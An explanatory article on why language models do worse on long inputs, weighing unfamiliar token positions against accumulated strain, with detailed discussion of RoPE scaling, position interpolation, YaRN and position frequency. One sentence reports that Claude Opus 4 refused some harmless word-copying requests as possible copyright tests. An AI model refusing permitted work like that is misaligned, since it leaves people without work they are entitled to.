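# Unfamiliar input lengths as an alternative to accumulated strain in explaining long-context failure

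## What is long-context failure, and what are the two explanations?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do worse on long inputs than on short ones. The drop is a long-context failure if only the input has grown and the task is otherwise no harder. For example, a model that reliably finds a fact in two pages may miss it in two hundred, even though the question and the sentence that answers it are the same. This matters because people now give models whole books, code repositories and long chat histories.

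Some writers compare the decline to human fatigue. On this view, processing a lot of text leaves the model in a worse condition. A rival view is that long inputs are unfamiliar. They put words at positions, and at distances from one another, that were rare or absent in training, and models tend to handle unfamiliar inputs badly however little text they have already processed.

### A test of 18 models

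*Context Rot* (2025), from the startup Chroma, is the best-known demonstration. Kelly Hong, Anton Troynikov and Jeff Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the leading models in July 2025. The phrase "context rot" was then about a month old, and Lee (2025), in *Context rot*, credits it to a commenter on the forum Hacker News.

Most of Chroma's experiments use a "needle in a haystack" test. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. For example, one question was about the best writing advice the asker had got from a college classmate, and the answer in one needle was to write every week. Chroma wrote eight needles per question, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it, and tested them at eight input lengths and eleven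 positions in the text. In each comparison, the question and needle stay the same while the amount of irrelevant text increases.

Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster for the loosely worded needles. The better models answered even those correctly when the input was short, so the wording alone cannot have been too hard for them. The needle's position in the text made no notable difference.

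A second experiment asked models to copy a run of one repeated word, such as "apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it, at lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. A trivial program can do this perfectly, but every model got worse as the run got longer. This result is harder to interpret than the needle result because the output grows with the input, giving the model more to write as well as more to read. A third experiment, on questions about old chats, has a similar weakness. All the models did better with extracts of about 300 tokens (word pieces) than with full histories of about 113,000, but as Chroma points out, the full history also requires the model to search for the relevant parts.

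In the copying test, a model still has to write something after its copying breaks down, and what it writes is poor evidence about why the copying broke down. On runs of about 5,000 words and more, a small model called Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and wrote that it was not in the mood, needed to "take a break" and might go to the beach. Of all the output in the test, this sounds the most like fatigue. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same test, produced strings of hyphens and stray syllables, and once what looks like part of a web address about sheriff's deputies in Orange County.

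Chroma acknowledges that it offers no mechanism for these results. On her own project page for the study, also titled *Context Rot*, Hong writes that the work began when she noticed a software agent making more nonsensical choices the further it got into a task, repeating the same mistake and losing track of important information. A tired programmer might behave in much the same way, which is probably why the comparison comes so easily. She also cautions that the results describe models as of July 2025 and that "More training may well lead to more consistent performance down the line."

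*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), a later study, suggests that the effect is common but uneven. It tested 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of input. The median model scored 10.4 percentage points lower at the longer length. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points each, but one model lost nothing, so a drop over that range is avoidable on that kind of task.

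### Tokens, positions and training length

A language model processes text as tokens and writes one token at a time, adding each to the input for the next. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can accept at once. According to Lee, context windows grew from 4,096 tokens in 2022 to a million in early 2024.

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which relate tokens to one another through attention. Before it produces a new token, the model compares the latest token with every earlier one, gives each a weight, and draws information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to one, so a longer input divides the same total among more tokens.

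The comparison between tokens contains no information about word order by itself, so designers add a signal that marks each token's position. In most current models, this signal makes the comparison depend on the distance between two tokens, regardless of their absolute positions. Moving a whole passage 10,000 positions later therefore changes nothing within the passage if its internal spacing stays the same. To make a short text unfamiliar to such a model, an experimenter has to increase the distances between its parts.

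The training length is the longest sequence the model received at a stated stage of training. If it was 2,048 tokens, training covered only distances between tokens from 0 to 2,047. An input of 3,000 tokens contains pairs of tokens that are further apart, and training never corrected the model's response to these larger distances, or unseen positions.

Other positions are rare in training but easy to overlook because they lie inside the training length. A full sequence of 2,048 tokens contains 2,047 pairs of immediate neighbours, 1,024 pairs at a distance of 1,024, and only one pair at a distance of 2,047. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that training adjusts a model in response to its errors, and positions that almost never occur add almost nothing to the adjustment.

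A model can handle an input badly even when the input fits its context window and the model has trained on inputs of that length. Researchers call the longest input at which a model still passes a stated test its effective context length. In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that Llama 3.1 70B has a window of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of only 64,000 on a widely used benchmark. They attribute the shortfall to positions that are rare in training.

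Unseen and rare positions are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Using an image classifier at night when it was trained on daylight photographs is another example. With long inputs, the relevant shift is in position, distance or length.

The Qwen models in Chroma's test show why the distinction matters. Chroma extended their window from 32,768 tokens to 131,072 with a method that adjusts the position signal, so failures far into the extended part might involve positions that were absent from the models' training. The beach passage failure is unlikely to be one of these, because 5,000 repetitions of "golden" probably come to about 5,000 tokens, well inside the original window even with the output added. If unfamiliar positions caused that failure, they were positions that were rare in training. A text that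 repeats one word 5,000 times also has unusual content, but the hypothesis about positions doesn't cover that kind of unfamiliarity.

### Two claims and their predictions

According to the unfamiliarity hypothesis, failure on a given task depends on how far the input's length, token positions and distances between tokens fall outside the range covered in training. Earlier work in the run would matter only because it pushes later tokens further outside that range.

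According to the accumulated strain hypothesis, failure depends on how much the system has already processed in a run, because earlier processing leaves it in a worse condition for what follows. A run is the continuous processing from the first token of the prompt to the last token of the answer. The hypothesis does not require that the system feel anything. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) call a progressive decline of this kind "cognitive fatigue" and define it by measurable signals.

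A transformer's weights, the numbers learned in training, ordinarily stay the same throughout a run, so it does not wear out the way a muscle does. The text so far carries over from one token to the next, along with intermediate results that the system stores for each token to avoid recomputing them. Any strain in an ordinary transformer would have to be in the text or the stored results, and both disappear when a new run starts with an empty window.

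It is also unclear what should count as "processed". Tokens are the obvious measure, but one could count jobs instead, and a prompt can grow longer without containing more jobs. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) tested prompts that pack many small items into one request. When each item was padded with irrelevant text until the average prompt was more than twice as long, success rates stayed broadly similar as long as the number of items was the same. That counts against a version of the strain explanation in which every token adds substantial strain. The strain may come from the items rather than the padding, but a request with more items is also a bigger task, and a drop in performance on a bigger task is not long-context failure in the strict sense.

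The two hypotheses are very hard to tell apart in everyday use, because the 50,000th token of an input is both far from the first and preceded by 49,999 others. Chroma's finding that performance falls with length fits either hypothesis. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the token positions while keeping the amount of processing fixed, or the reverse.

| Change | Unfamiliarity predicts | Accumulated strain predicts | Same prediction? |
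|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The same text gets more familiar positions | Better performance | No change: the model processes just as much | No |
| (b) A short text gets remote positions | Worse performance | No change: little processing has gone before | No |
| (c) The model trains on long inputs | Better performance, at the lengths that training now covers | Better performance, if training builds tolerance | **Yes** |
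| (d) Earlier work disappears but positions stay as they were | Performance stays poor | Better performance | No |
| (e) A new task follows the old one in the same run | Worse than on a fresh start | Worse than on a fresh start | **Yes** |

Row (c) would favor unfamiliarity over strain only if training could not reduce strain. But the strain hypothesis is compatible with training helping, just as runners still get tired but tire later with training. Hong's remark that more training may bring steadier performance is therefore compatible with both explanations.

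Row (e) covers the situation that users notice, when the fifth request in a long chat goes worse than the first. The new request comes after a lot of processing and shares the window with distant text. Clearing the window first removes both conditions at once, so an improvement doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this remedy in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They had the model Mistral 7B recite the relevant part of a long input and then solve the problem from the recited text alone. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. This result is equally consistent with the model having had a rest and with the problem having returned to familiar positions.

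The informative rows are (a), (b) and (d). For row (a), An and colleagues replaced the rare large distances in a long text with smaller, well-trained ones, without changing the text or the model's weights. Scores on long-context benchmarks rose by more than 10 points for two large models, a gain that the strain explanation gives no reason to expect.

An experiment by Du and colleagues bears on both (b) and (d). They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question, which left a short text with a large gap in it. On a simple task, adding up three variables from a list, the largest gap lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 50 points from 97% and Mistral 7B's by 34 points from 66%. If the earlier text were the only cause of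 the failure, masking it should have prevented these losses.

However, ordinary training includes no texts with an empty stretch of 30,000 positions in the middle, so the masked input is strange in a way that a real long document is not. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) says that masking "is not a length baseline". The experiment supports the claim that remote positions can do damage without accumulated text, but it doesn't show whether they do most of the damage in a normal long input. Row (a), where all the text stays in place, comes closer to testing that.

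### Other causes, and combinations

There are other possible explanations besides these two hypotheses, and the ideas are easy to confuse. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, compares models to people with limited working memory and describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes. A few lines later, it mentions that short sequences are more common in training than long ones, so models have less experience with dependencies across a whole long context. The second idea is unfamiliarity. The first sounds like strain, since "depletes" suggests a stock that work uses up, but it would be a mistake to read it that way without more evidence.

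The total attention available for each new token is the same at the end of a run as at the beginning, but it is spread over more tokens. Deleting half of those tokens immediately restores the share for the rest.

This thinning of attention, or attention dispersion, depends on what the window holds now, not on how much work came before. Like strain, dispersion predicts that performance improves when earlier material disappears, so an improvement in row (d) of the table would not by itself establish strain.

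There is decent evidence that dispersion matters. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* reports 126,473 trials on five small open models. With neutral filler, four of the five maintained accuracy between 0.97 and 1.00 up to 4,000 tokens, and one of those four did so up to 32,000. The attention remaining on the relevant evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length (on a logarithmic scale) explained 2 to 8%.

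That result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that performance drops substantially even when the filler is only blank space. But the two experiments may measure different steps, since the small models had to retrieve something, whereas Du and colleagues scored the solution of a problem. They also found retrieval fairly robust. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, while its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Longer inputs may therefore impair a model's ability to use a fact much more than its ability to find it.

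Some failures on long inputs fit none of these categories. In Chroma's copying test, Claude Opus 4 declined 2.89% of attempts, sometimes because it treated the request as a possible test of whether it would reproduce copyrighted text. Chroma excluded these refusals from its scores.

Unfamiliar lengths and accumulated strain can also both contribute to long-context failure, either in different cases or in the same one. For example, a model might make a small error because two facts are separated by a distance that was rare in training. The error then stays in the text, where it can affect every later token, so accumulation worsens a decline that the unfamiliar distance started.

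## Why do models fail at positions they never saw in training?

A position is most clearly unfamiliar when it never occurred in training. When a model processes a text twice as long as its training length without any adjustment, its predictions usually break down soon after that length. Researchers have traced much of this breakdown to particular numbers in the signal that encodes position. Changing those numbers removes most of the breakdown, sometimes without further training.

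### Why attention needs a position signal

For every token, a transformer computes a query and a key, both vectors (lists of numbers). To calculate how much the latest token should draw from an earlier one, the model multiplies the latest token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get an attention score. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

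This calculation ignores word order. Shuffling the earlier tokens would leave each one's key, and therefore its score, unchanged, so the latest token would draw the same mixture from them. At the final full stop, "the dog chased the cat" would give the same result as "the cat chased the dog". A positional encoding prevents this by making the score depend on the tokens' positions.

Strictly, that is true only of a single layer of attention. Models have many layers, and in a model that writes from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has one token to draw on and the hundredth has a hundred, and later layers can detect this difference. Some models therefore work without any positional encoding, but they too fail at unfamiliar positions. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that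 such models form their own positional vectors. Past the context window, these vectors leave the range covered in training, and the attention pattern collapses. The paper's remedy is to stretch the vectors from inside the window over the longer input.

### Learned vectors and distance penalties

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, used learned absolute position vectors. Training produces one vector for each position, and the model adds the matching vector to each token before the first layer. If the training length is 2,048, there are 2,048 vectors and none for position 2,049. Such a model has no way to represent a token past its limit, so it doesn't get gradually worse there.

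*Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, also offered a fixed alternative that computes each position's vector from sine and cosine waves. The formula gives a vector for any position, however large, and the paper suggested it might let a model handle longer texts than it had trained on. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) tested this in *Train Short, Test Long*. They trained copies of a 247-million-parameter model that differed only in their position method, using 512-token stretches of Wikipedia text. Then they measured how well each copy predicted text in much longer stretches.

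One of the methods was their own, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which adds nothing to the tokens. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score:

score = query · key − slope × distance

Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own fixed slope. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. The comparison also included RoPE and a method from Google's T5 model. The T5 method adds a learned number that depends on distance to each score, and uses the same number for all distances beyond a certain point.

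The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts about as well as if it were choosing evenly among 20 possible next tokens.

| Tokens in the input | Sine waves | RoPE | T5 method | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (training length) | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 1,012 | 43.54 | 21.37 | 18.79 | 18.73 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
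| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

More context should make prediction easier, and for the first few dozen tokens past the training length it did, even when positions were encoded with sine waves. Beyond that, the methods' results differed enormously. In a larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the sine-wave version got worse as soon as the input was one token over the training length.

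All the copies in the table processed the same amount of the same text, so a general decline from processing many tokens can't explain why one finished at 373 and another at 18. This was early evidence that the position signal matters. It is weaker evidence against accumulated strain than it looks, though, because ALiBi makes distant text almost irrelevant. Even in the head with the gentlest slope, a token 1,000 positions back loses 3.9 points of score, which leaves it about 2% of the weight of an equally relevant neighbour. At 10,000 positions, it gets almost no weight. If old text did carry strain forward, ALiBi's distance penalty would suppress that too.

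Press and colleagues attribute most of ALiBi's falling perplexity to how they split the test text. They cut it into separate stretches, and the first tokens of each stretch are hard to predict because so little comes before them. Longer stretches mean fewer such tokens, so the average improves even if the model makes no use of distant text. ALiBi avoids the breakdown, but that doesn't mean it makes good use of a long input.

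Vetcha (2026), in *Towards Infinite Length Extrapolation*, trained models of 30 million parameters on children's stories, in windows of 64 to 256 tokens, and found that perplexity rose steeply past the training length with ALiBi as well as with RoPE. Press and colleagues also trained an ALiBi model on stretches of only 64 tokens, but its perplexity kept falling as inputs grew to 3,072 tokens. Their model was about eight times larger and their tests were more extensive, so I would not put much weight on Vetcha's result.

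### How RoPE turns position into angles

Most current open models use RoPE (rotary position embedding), so its behaviour beyond the training length matters most in practice. RoPE takes the d numbers of a query or key two at a time and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. If the token stands at position m, RoPE turns the arrow of pair i through an angle of

m · b^(−2i/d) radians

where i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b, called the base, is usually 10,000. Pair 0 turns fastest, and each later pair turns a little more slowly than the one before.

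The attention score is then a sum over the pairs. Each pair contributes the product of the lengths of the query's and key's arrows and the cosine of the angle between them. If the query is at position m and the key at position n, RoPE turns the query's arrow by m steps and the key's by n, which changes the angle between them by m − n steps. Position therefore affects the score only through the distance between the query and the key.

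Meta's Llama 2, for example, has a training length of 4,096, b = 10,000 and d = 128, which gives 64 pairs.

Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57°, per token, so it completes a full turn every 6.3 tokens and about 650 turns within the training length. Pair 32 takes 628 tokens per turn. Pair 45 takes about 4,080, just short enough to complete one turn within the training length. The 46 pairs from 0 to 45 therefore pass through every possible angle during training, and greater distances only repeat those angles.

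The other 18 pairs never complete a turn within the training length of 4,096 tokens. The slowest, pair 63, needs about 54,400 tokens for a full turn, so it turns only about 27° in training. At position 8,192 it reaches about 54°, and the angles between 27° and 54° did not occur in training. If the two arrows of this pair start out aligned, the cosine of the angle between them falls from 1 to 0.89 over the training length and then to 0.59 over the next 4,096 tokens.

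Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) remark in *YaRN* that an encoding of relative distance ought to cope with longer texts, so its failure should be surprising. They attribute the failure to the slow pairs, which encode more than relative distance. A slow pair never repeats an angle during training, so each of its angles corresponds to exactly one distance, and a token's distance from the first token is its position. The slow pairs therefore work like a ruler with 4,096 marks, and a longer text extends past the last mark.

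### Why the damage spreads to nearby text

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, failed beyond its training length of 2,048 tokens even when the text it needed was nearby. With a question at position 3,000, the model couldn't use evidence at position 2,900, although a distance of 100 tokens occurs constantly in training. This failure is much worse than if the model had ignored only the text beyond the distances it had trained on.

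The model fails because the question at position 3,000 also gets an attention score for every token more than 2,048 positions back, and nothing in training kept those scores within reasonable bounds. Since the softmax raises e to the power of each score, a distant token whose score is 10 points too high gets about 22,000 times the weight it should have. That leaves almost no weight for the useful token 100 positions away.

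Chen's team at Meta also showed why we should expect extreme scores. The attention score, as a function of distance, is a sum of 64 waves, and a sum of that many waves can take almost any shape. The team used RoPE's own wavelengths to fit a curve through random points with scores between about −1 and 1 at distances up to 2,048. The curve was well behaved within that range but went past 8,000 outside it, and almost every curve they tried had the same defect.

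These curves ran through random points and did not come from a trained model, so they show only that a collapse is easy to produce. New angles make the collapse possible, but its severity depends on what else the model has learned. In the experiment on Wikipedia text, doubling the input length raised RoPE's perplexity from 20 to only 21. In the smallest LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, doubling it raised perplexity from 7 to over 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the size of the query and key values matters, and that a training method which kept them small might prevent the worst of the collapse.

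### Position interpolation

If unseen angles cause the failure, bringing the angles back into the trained range should cure it. The simplest way is position interpolation, which Chen and colleagues and a pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev proposed at about the same time. With a training length of L and a desired length of L′, it replaces each position m by

m · L / L′

before computing the angles. To go from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, it halves every position number. The last token gets position 4,096 instead of 8,192, and pair 63 is back at 27°. Odd-numbered tokens end up at half positions such as 1.5, which training didn't cover either, but these lie between familiar values. The waves are smooth, so the score at 1.5 can't be very different from the scores at 1 and 2. Chen's team proved an upper bound on how far an interpolated score can stray, and it is about 600 times smaller than the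 corresponding bound for unseen distances.

They tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using books of up to 8,192 tokens. The model's perplexity was 7.20 at its original length of 2,048 tokens.

| Positions | Further training steps | Perplexity at 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | over 1,000 |
| Interpolated | 0 | 16.10 |
| Interpolated | 200 | 7.12 |
| Interpolated | 1,000 | 6.95 |
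| Original | 10,000 | 7.69 |

The first two rows differ only in their position numbers, so the fall from over 1,000 to 16 is evidence against accumulated strain as the cause of the collapse.

But a perplexity of 16 is still more than twice the model's usual level. Extending the model to 16,384 tokens without further training gave a perplexity of 112, which fell to 7.05 after 200 training steps. Interpolation alone removes most of the collapse, and a little training then adapts the model to the tighter spacing.

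The last row shows that training a model directly on the new positions is much harder. After 10,000 steps on long texts with the original numbering, the explosion had gone, but the model predicted long texts slightly worse than short ones. The team found the reason by hiding a five-digit number in repetitive filler and asking for it at the end. They recorded the greatest distance at which a model still found the number at least 20% of the time. With interpolated positions, this distance reached the full 8,192 tokens after 200 steps. With the original positions, it rose only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps. That model no longer produced wild scores, but it still couldn't use distant text. It had trained on long inputs for far more steps, so practice on them evidently wasn't enough by itself.

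Interpolation worsens performance on short inputs. Halving the position numbers halves the angle between neighbouring tokens, so pair 0 turns by 29° per token instead of 57°. At a sixteenfold extension it turns by less than 4°, which makes word order harder for the model to detect. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short paragraphs, the original model scored 76.1%, the version extended to 8,192 tokens scored 73.2%, and the version extended to 32,768 scored 64.7%. Some of that loss may come from the extra training rather than the spacing, because the 8,192-token version scored 75.5% when trained on a different dataset.

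### NTK-aware scaling and YaRN

Only the slow pairs leave their trained range, so there is no need to squeeze the fast ones. NTK-aware scaling, which circulated online before anyone described it in a paper, builds on this idea. It is named after the neural tangent kernel, a theory of what neural networks learn easily. The theory predicts that networks have trouble learning fine detail if their input contains no fast-changing components, which in RoPE are the fast pairs.

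The method raises the base b and leaves the position numbers unchanged. Pair 0 still turns by one radian per token, but each later pair slows more than the one before it. In the worked case, raising b from 10,000 to about 20,200 slows pair 32 by a factor of 1.4 and pair 63 by a factor of 2.

Raising the base still leaves some middle pairs outside the range of angles seen in training. Pair 50, for example, covers 176° in training and would reach 352° at position 8,192 with the original base. The higher base reduces that only to 203°. Peng and colleagues add that the best base for a given extension usually has to be found by trial and error.

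Their refinement, NTK-by-parts, treats each pair according to how many turns it makes within the training length. For the Llama models, they recommend full interpolation for pairs that make less than one turn, no change for pairs that make more than 32, and a mixture for those in between. In the worked case, 18 of the 64 pairs get full interpolation, 21 stay unchanged and 25 get a mixture. The next table compares the methods for an extension from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens.

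| | In training | No scaling | Position interpolation | NTK-aware | NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 0, angle between neighbours | 57° | 57° | 29° | 57° | 57° |
| Pair 50, angle at the greatest distance | 176° | 352° | 176° | 203° | 176° |
| Pair 63, angle at the greatest distance | 27° | 54° | 27° | 27° | 27° |

Only NTK-by-parts matches the training column in every row. YaRN ("yet another RoPE extension method") is NTK-by-parts plus a step that multiplies all attention scores by a factor above one, which increases the differences between the attention weights. For an extension by a factor of s, the recommended multiplier is (0.1 · ln s + 1)², or about 1.6 when s is 16. The multiplier counteracts attention dispersion and does not affect unseen angles, so an improvement from YaRN is not due only to familiar positions.

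Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2 to 65,536 tokens with 400 steps of further training. By my arithmetic, those steps used about 1.7 billion tokens, and they report that this was less than 0.1% of the original training data. Another 200 steps extended the model to about 128,000 tokens, although no text in those steps was longer than 65,536 tokens. This is a real case of length generalisation, and the angles help explain it. Positions were scaled down by 32, so even the last of the 128,000 tokens has slow-pair angles within the range covered by the original training.

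NTK-aware scaling can work without further training if the scaling factor adjusts to the current length of the input. This dynamic version changes nothing until the text exceeds the training length, then raises the base only as far as necessary. An early Qwen model used the dynamic version, while Meta's Code Llama used the fixed version with a base of one million.

### Which pairs do the damage?

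Pair 63 illustrates an unseen angle most clearly, but it may not be the main cause of failure. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, with each pair's speed learned during training. The models had 32 pairs and a training length of 2,048 tokens. In every model, training slowed the slowest pairs almost to a standstill, and one pair of middling speed came to supply most of the information about position. Switching off this pair more than doubled the model's perplexity, while switching off the next most important one raised it by about 7%.

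In the largest model, the dominant pair had a wavelength of about 4,170 tokens, roughly twice the training length, so it made almost exactly half a turn in training. Over that half turn, it lowered the scores of other tokens according to their distance. At distances just past the training length, the wave crossed zero and the pair raised scores it should have lowered. Without scaling, these models collapsed even faster than ordinary RoPE models.

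Karypis and colleagues then applied position interpolation to only this pair out of 32, which restored its familiar angles, and left the others unchanged at positions unseen in training. The collapse did not happen, and average perplexity beyond the training length was 8.97, nearly as good as the 8.78 they got by applying YaRN to the same model. Neither result involved further training.

This diagnosis of long-context failure is very precise, but it doesn't transfer directly to other models. Models with ordinary, fixed RoPE speeds have no single dominant pair. In the versions that the same team trained for comparison, the information about position was spread over several pairs, each with a much smaller effect, so repairing one pair would probably help less. The slowest pairs still seem to matter little for position in ordinary models. The team cites earlier work in which stopping their rotation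 in an already trained model did little harm. In the worked case, pair 50 or 51 would make about half a turn in training, so the pairs around there are more plausible causes of failure than pair 63.

### Unseen angles and attention dispersion

*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats unseen angles and attention dispersion as two separate reasons why RoPE models fail past their training length, and its method addresses only the angles.

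Jet-Long leaves RoPE unchanged for tokens up to 2,048 positions apart. For more distant tokens, it divides the position numbers by G, the smallest whole number that fits the whole text into the model's original window, and rounds down. The Qwen3 models it was tested on have an original window of 32,768 tokens. For a text four times as long, G is 4, so tokens 100,000 to 100,003 all get position 25,000. Each token keeps its own key and content, so attention is still spread over just as many tokens as before.

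The team tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RULER, a set of 13 artificial tasks that involve finding and tracking information. They used six input lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. None of the methods involved further training.

| Method | Average RULER score |
|---|---|
| No scaling | 68.0 |
| YaRN | 67.2 |
| Dynamic NTK-aware scaling | 77.5 |
| Jet-Long | 81.2 |

These averages understate the effect on long inputs because four of the six lengths fit into the original window, where Jet-Long and dynamic scaling change nothing. Nearly all the gain must therefore come from the other two lengths, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, where it is about 40 points for Jet-Long and 28 for dynamic scaling. YaRN does badly here because its fixed factor also alters short inputs. It lowered the smallest model's overall score by 8 points, although it raised the largest model's by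 5.

A 40-point gain with dispersion left in place suggests that unseen angles cause most of the harm when a model runs far past its window. Tang and colleagues caution that familiar angles don't guarantee that the model's internal calculations on a long text resemble those in training. The comparison is also with an unadjusted model, which hardly anyone would deliberately run so far past its window. The gain shows how harmful unseen positions are when they occur, but not how often they cause failures on users' long documents.

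Unseen positions probably don't cause failures very often in models used within their advertised windows. Developers have had position scaling since 2023, and they commonly combine it with training on long texts. Yet models still fail at lengths that their training covered, as Llama 3.1 70B does in the upper half of its window.

Even the LeRoPE experiments include failures on inputs no longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training. Karypis and colleagues tested retrieval on such inputs. All their largest models scored near the maximum with a single needle, but they made mistakes when the text also contained similar needles as decoys. The models had seen every position in those inputs during training, but some distances were rare, such as the almost 2,048 tokens between a needle at the very start of a full-length text and the question.

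## Why are long distances rare even within the training length?

Only long texts contain words that are 2,000 tokens apart, and even they contain few such pairs, while every text contains neighbouring words. A model can therefore have very little training on the longest distances in an input, even when the input is within its training length. An and colleagues report that most open models have an effective context length below half of their training length, which they attribute to this uneven training.

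### How often each distance occurs

An and colleagues measure practice by position frequency, the number of token pairs at a given distance in the training data:

f(i) = Σ max(|s| − i, 0)

The sum runs over all training sequences s, |s| is the number of tokens in s, and i is the distance. A sequence of 500 tokens adds 400 token pairs at distance 100 and none at distance 600. Each token also attends to itself, so f(0) is the number of tokens in the training data.

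If every training sequence has the full 2,048 tokens, each one contains 2,098,176 token pairs. The longer half of the distances (1,024 tokens or more) accounts for 524,800 of these pairs, or 25%, and the longest quarter (1,536 or more) accounts for 131,328, or about 6%.

The same shares hold at any training length. In full sequences of length L, about (1 − x)² of the token pairs are at least x · L apart. If a model trained only on full sequences of 128,000 tokens, 1% of the token pairs would fall in the longest tenth of distances. But longer sequences make any fixed distance more common. One sequence of 4,096 tokens contains 2,816 token pairs at distance 1,280, while two sequences of 2,048 tokens contain a total of 1,536.

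### Short documents

Real training data includes many short documents, which contain no long distances. An and colleagues counted token pairs in SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens, using a training length of 2,048. About 20% of the sequences were 256 to 512 tokens long. Another 20% or so were close to 2,048, because the usual procedure cuts longer documents into pieces of that length.

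| Training data | Token pairs at least 1,024 apart | Token pairs at least 1,536 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence has 2,048 tokens | 25% | 6.3% |
| SlimPajama | under 20% | under 5% |
| All lengths up to 2,048 are equally common | 12.5% | 1.6% |

The drop from 25% to under 20% understates the loss of distant token pairs. The number of pairs in a document grows with the square of its length, so short documents add few pairs and barely change the percentages. Suppose half of all training tokens are in full sequences and half are in documents of 400 tokens. The share of pairs at least 1,024 tokens apart is then still 21%, but the model gets only half as many of them per training token as it would from full sequences alone.

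Training software often packs several short documents into one sequence to save computation. An and colleagues did this too, but kept attention within each document. If attention crossed document borders, each distance would occur as often as it does in full-length sequences, but the distant tokens would belong to unrelated documents and would seldom help with prediction.

The skew persists in data for much longer windows. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP*, a 2026 paper on training infrastructure, describes an internal pretraining set with sequences of up to 512,000 tokens. Their lengths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, with many short sequences and a few very long ones. *Skrull* (2025) reports that in the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3 models, 99.89% of the sequences average under 1,000 tokens and the other 0.11% average about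 37,000. A sequence of 37,000 tokens covers less than a third of the distances in a window of 128,000.

### Two models trained from scratch

To test whether rarity matters, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on SlimPajama for one trillion tokens each. One had a training length of 2,048 tokens (2K) and the other 4,096 (4K).

They measured each model's effective context length after every 10 billion tokens of training. They hid four six-digit numbers in a collection of essays and asked the model for them at the end. The model passed if it found at least two. They lengthened the text by 128 tokens at a time until the model failed, with 500 trials at each length.

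The 2K and 4K models both began to find the numbers after about 50 billion tokens of training and reached an effective length of 1,024 tokens after about 300 billion. The 4K model then reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the 2K model needed about a trillion.

Position frequency accounts for this pattern fairly well. Distances up to about 1,024 appeared about equally often in the two models' training, but longer distances appeared increasingly more often in the 4K model's. At a distance of 1,400, full sequences of 4,096 tokens supply 2.1 times as many token pairs per training token as full sequences of 2,048, not far from the 2.5-fold difference in the training the models needed. When the team plotted effective length against position frequency instead of training tokens, the two curves lined up. Each model reached an effective length of 1,280 when it had trained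 on about 100 billion token pairs at that distance.

At 400 billion tokens, the two models had done the same amount of training on the same corpus, so the 4K model's lead can't come from more training. Accumulated strain could explain the lead only if training on longer sequences builds tolerance, and it doesn't explain why the curves line up when plotted against position frequency.

Still, the experiment covers only two small models, one kind of task and training lengths of up to 4,096 tokens. Each run took about a month on 16 processors, so repeating the experiment is expensive.

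More importantly, the team did not vary position frequency alone, and acknowledge that it is hard to control directly. More training improves a model in many ways besides its practice at long distances. A longer training length also leaves more documents whole and puts 1,400 tokens near the middle of the model's range instead of near the end. A cleaner test would keep the training length and the number of tokens fixed and change only the mix of long and short documents.

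The location of the failures offers some further support. An and colleagues ran the four-number test on 13 open models and found that most failures involved numbers in the first third of the text, furthest from the question. Llama 3.1 8B got much worse once the distance exceeded about 90,000 tokens. In a text of fixed length, the model processes the same amount before it answers wherever the numbers are, so total processing can't explain why the distant ones are harder. *LaMPE* (2025), which describes a method for renumbering positions in long texts, reports a similar boundary in two Llama chat models, whose perplexity rose substantially when the new position numbers extended past three quarters of the original training window.

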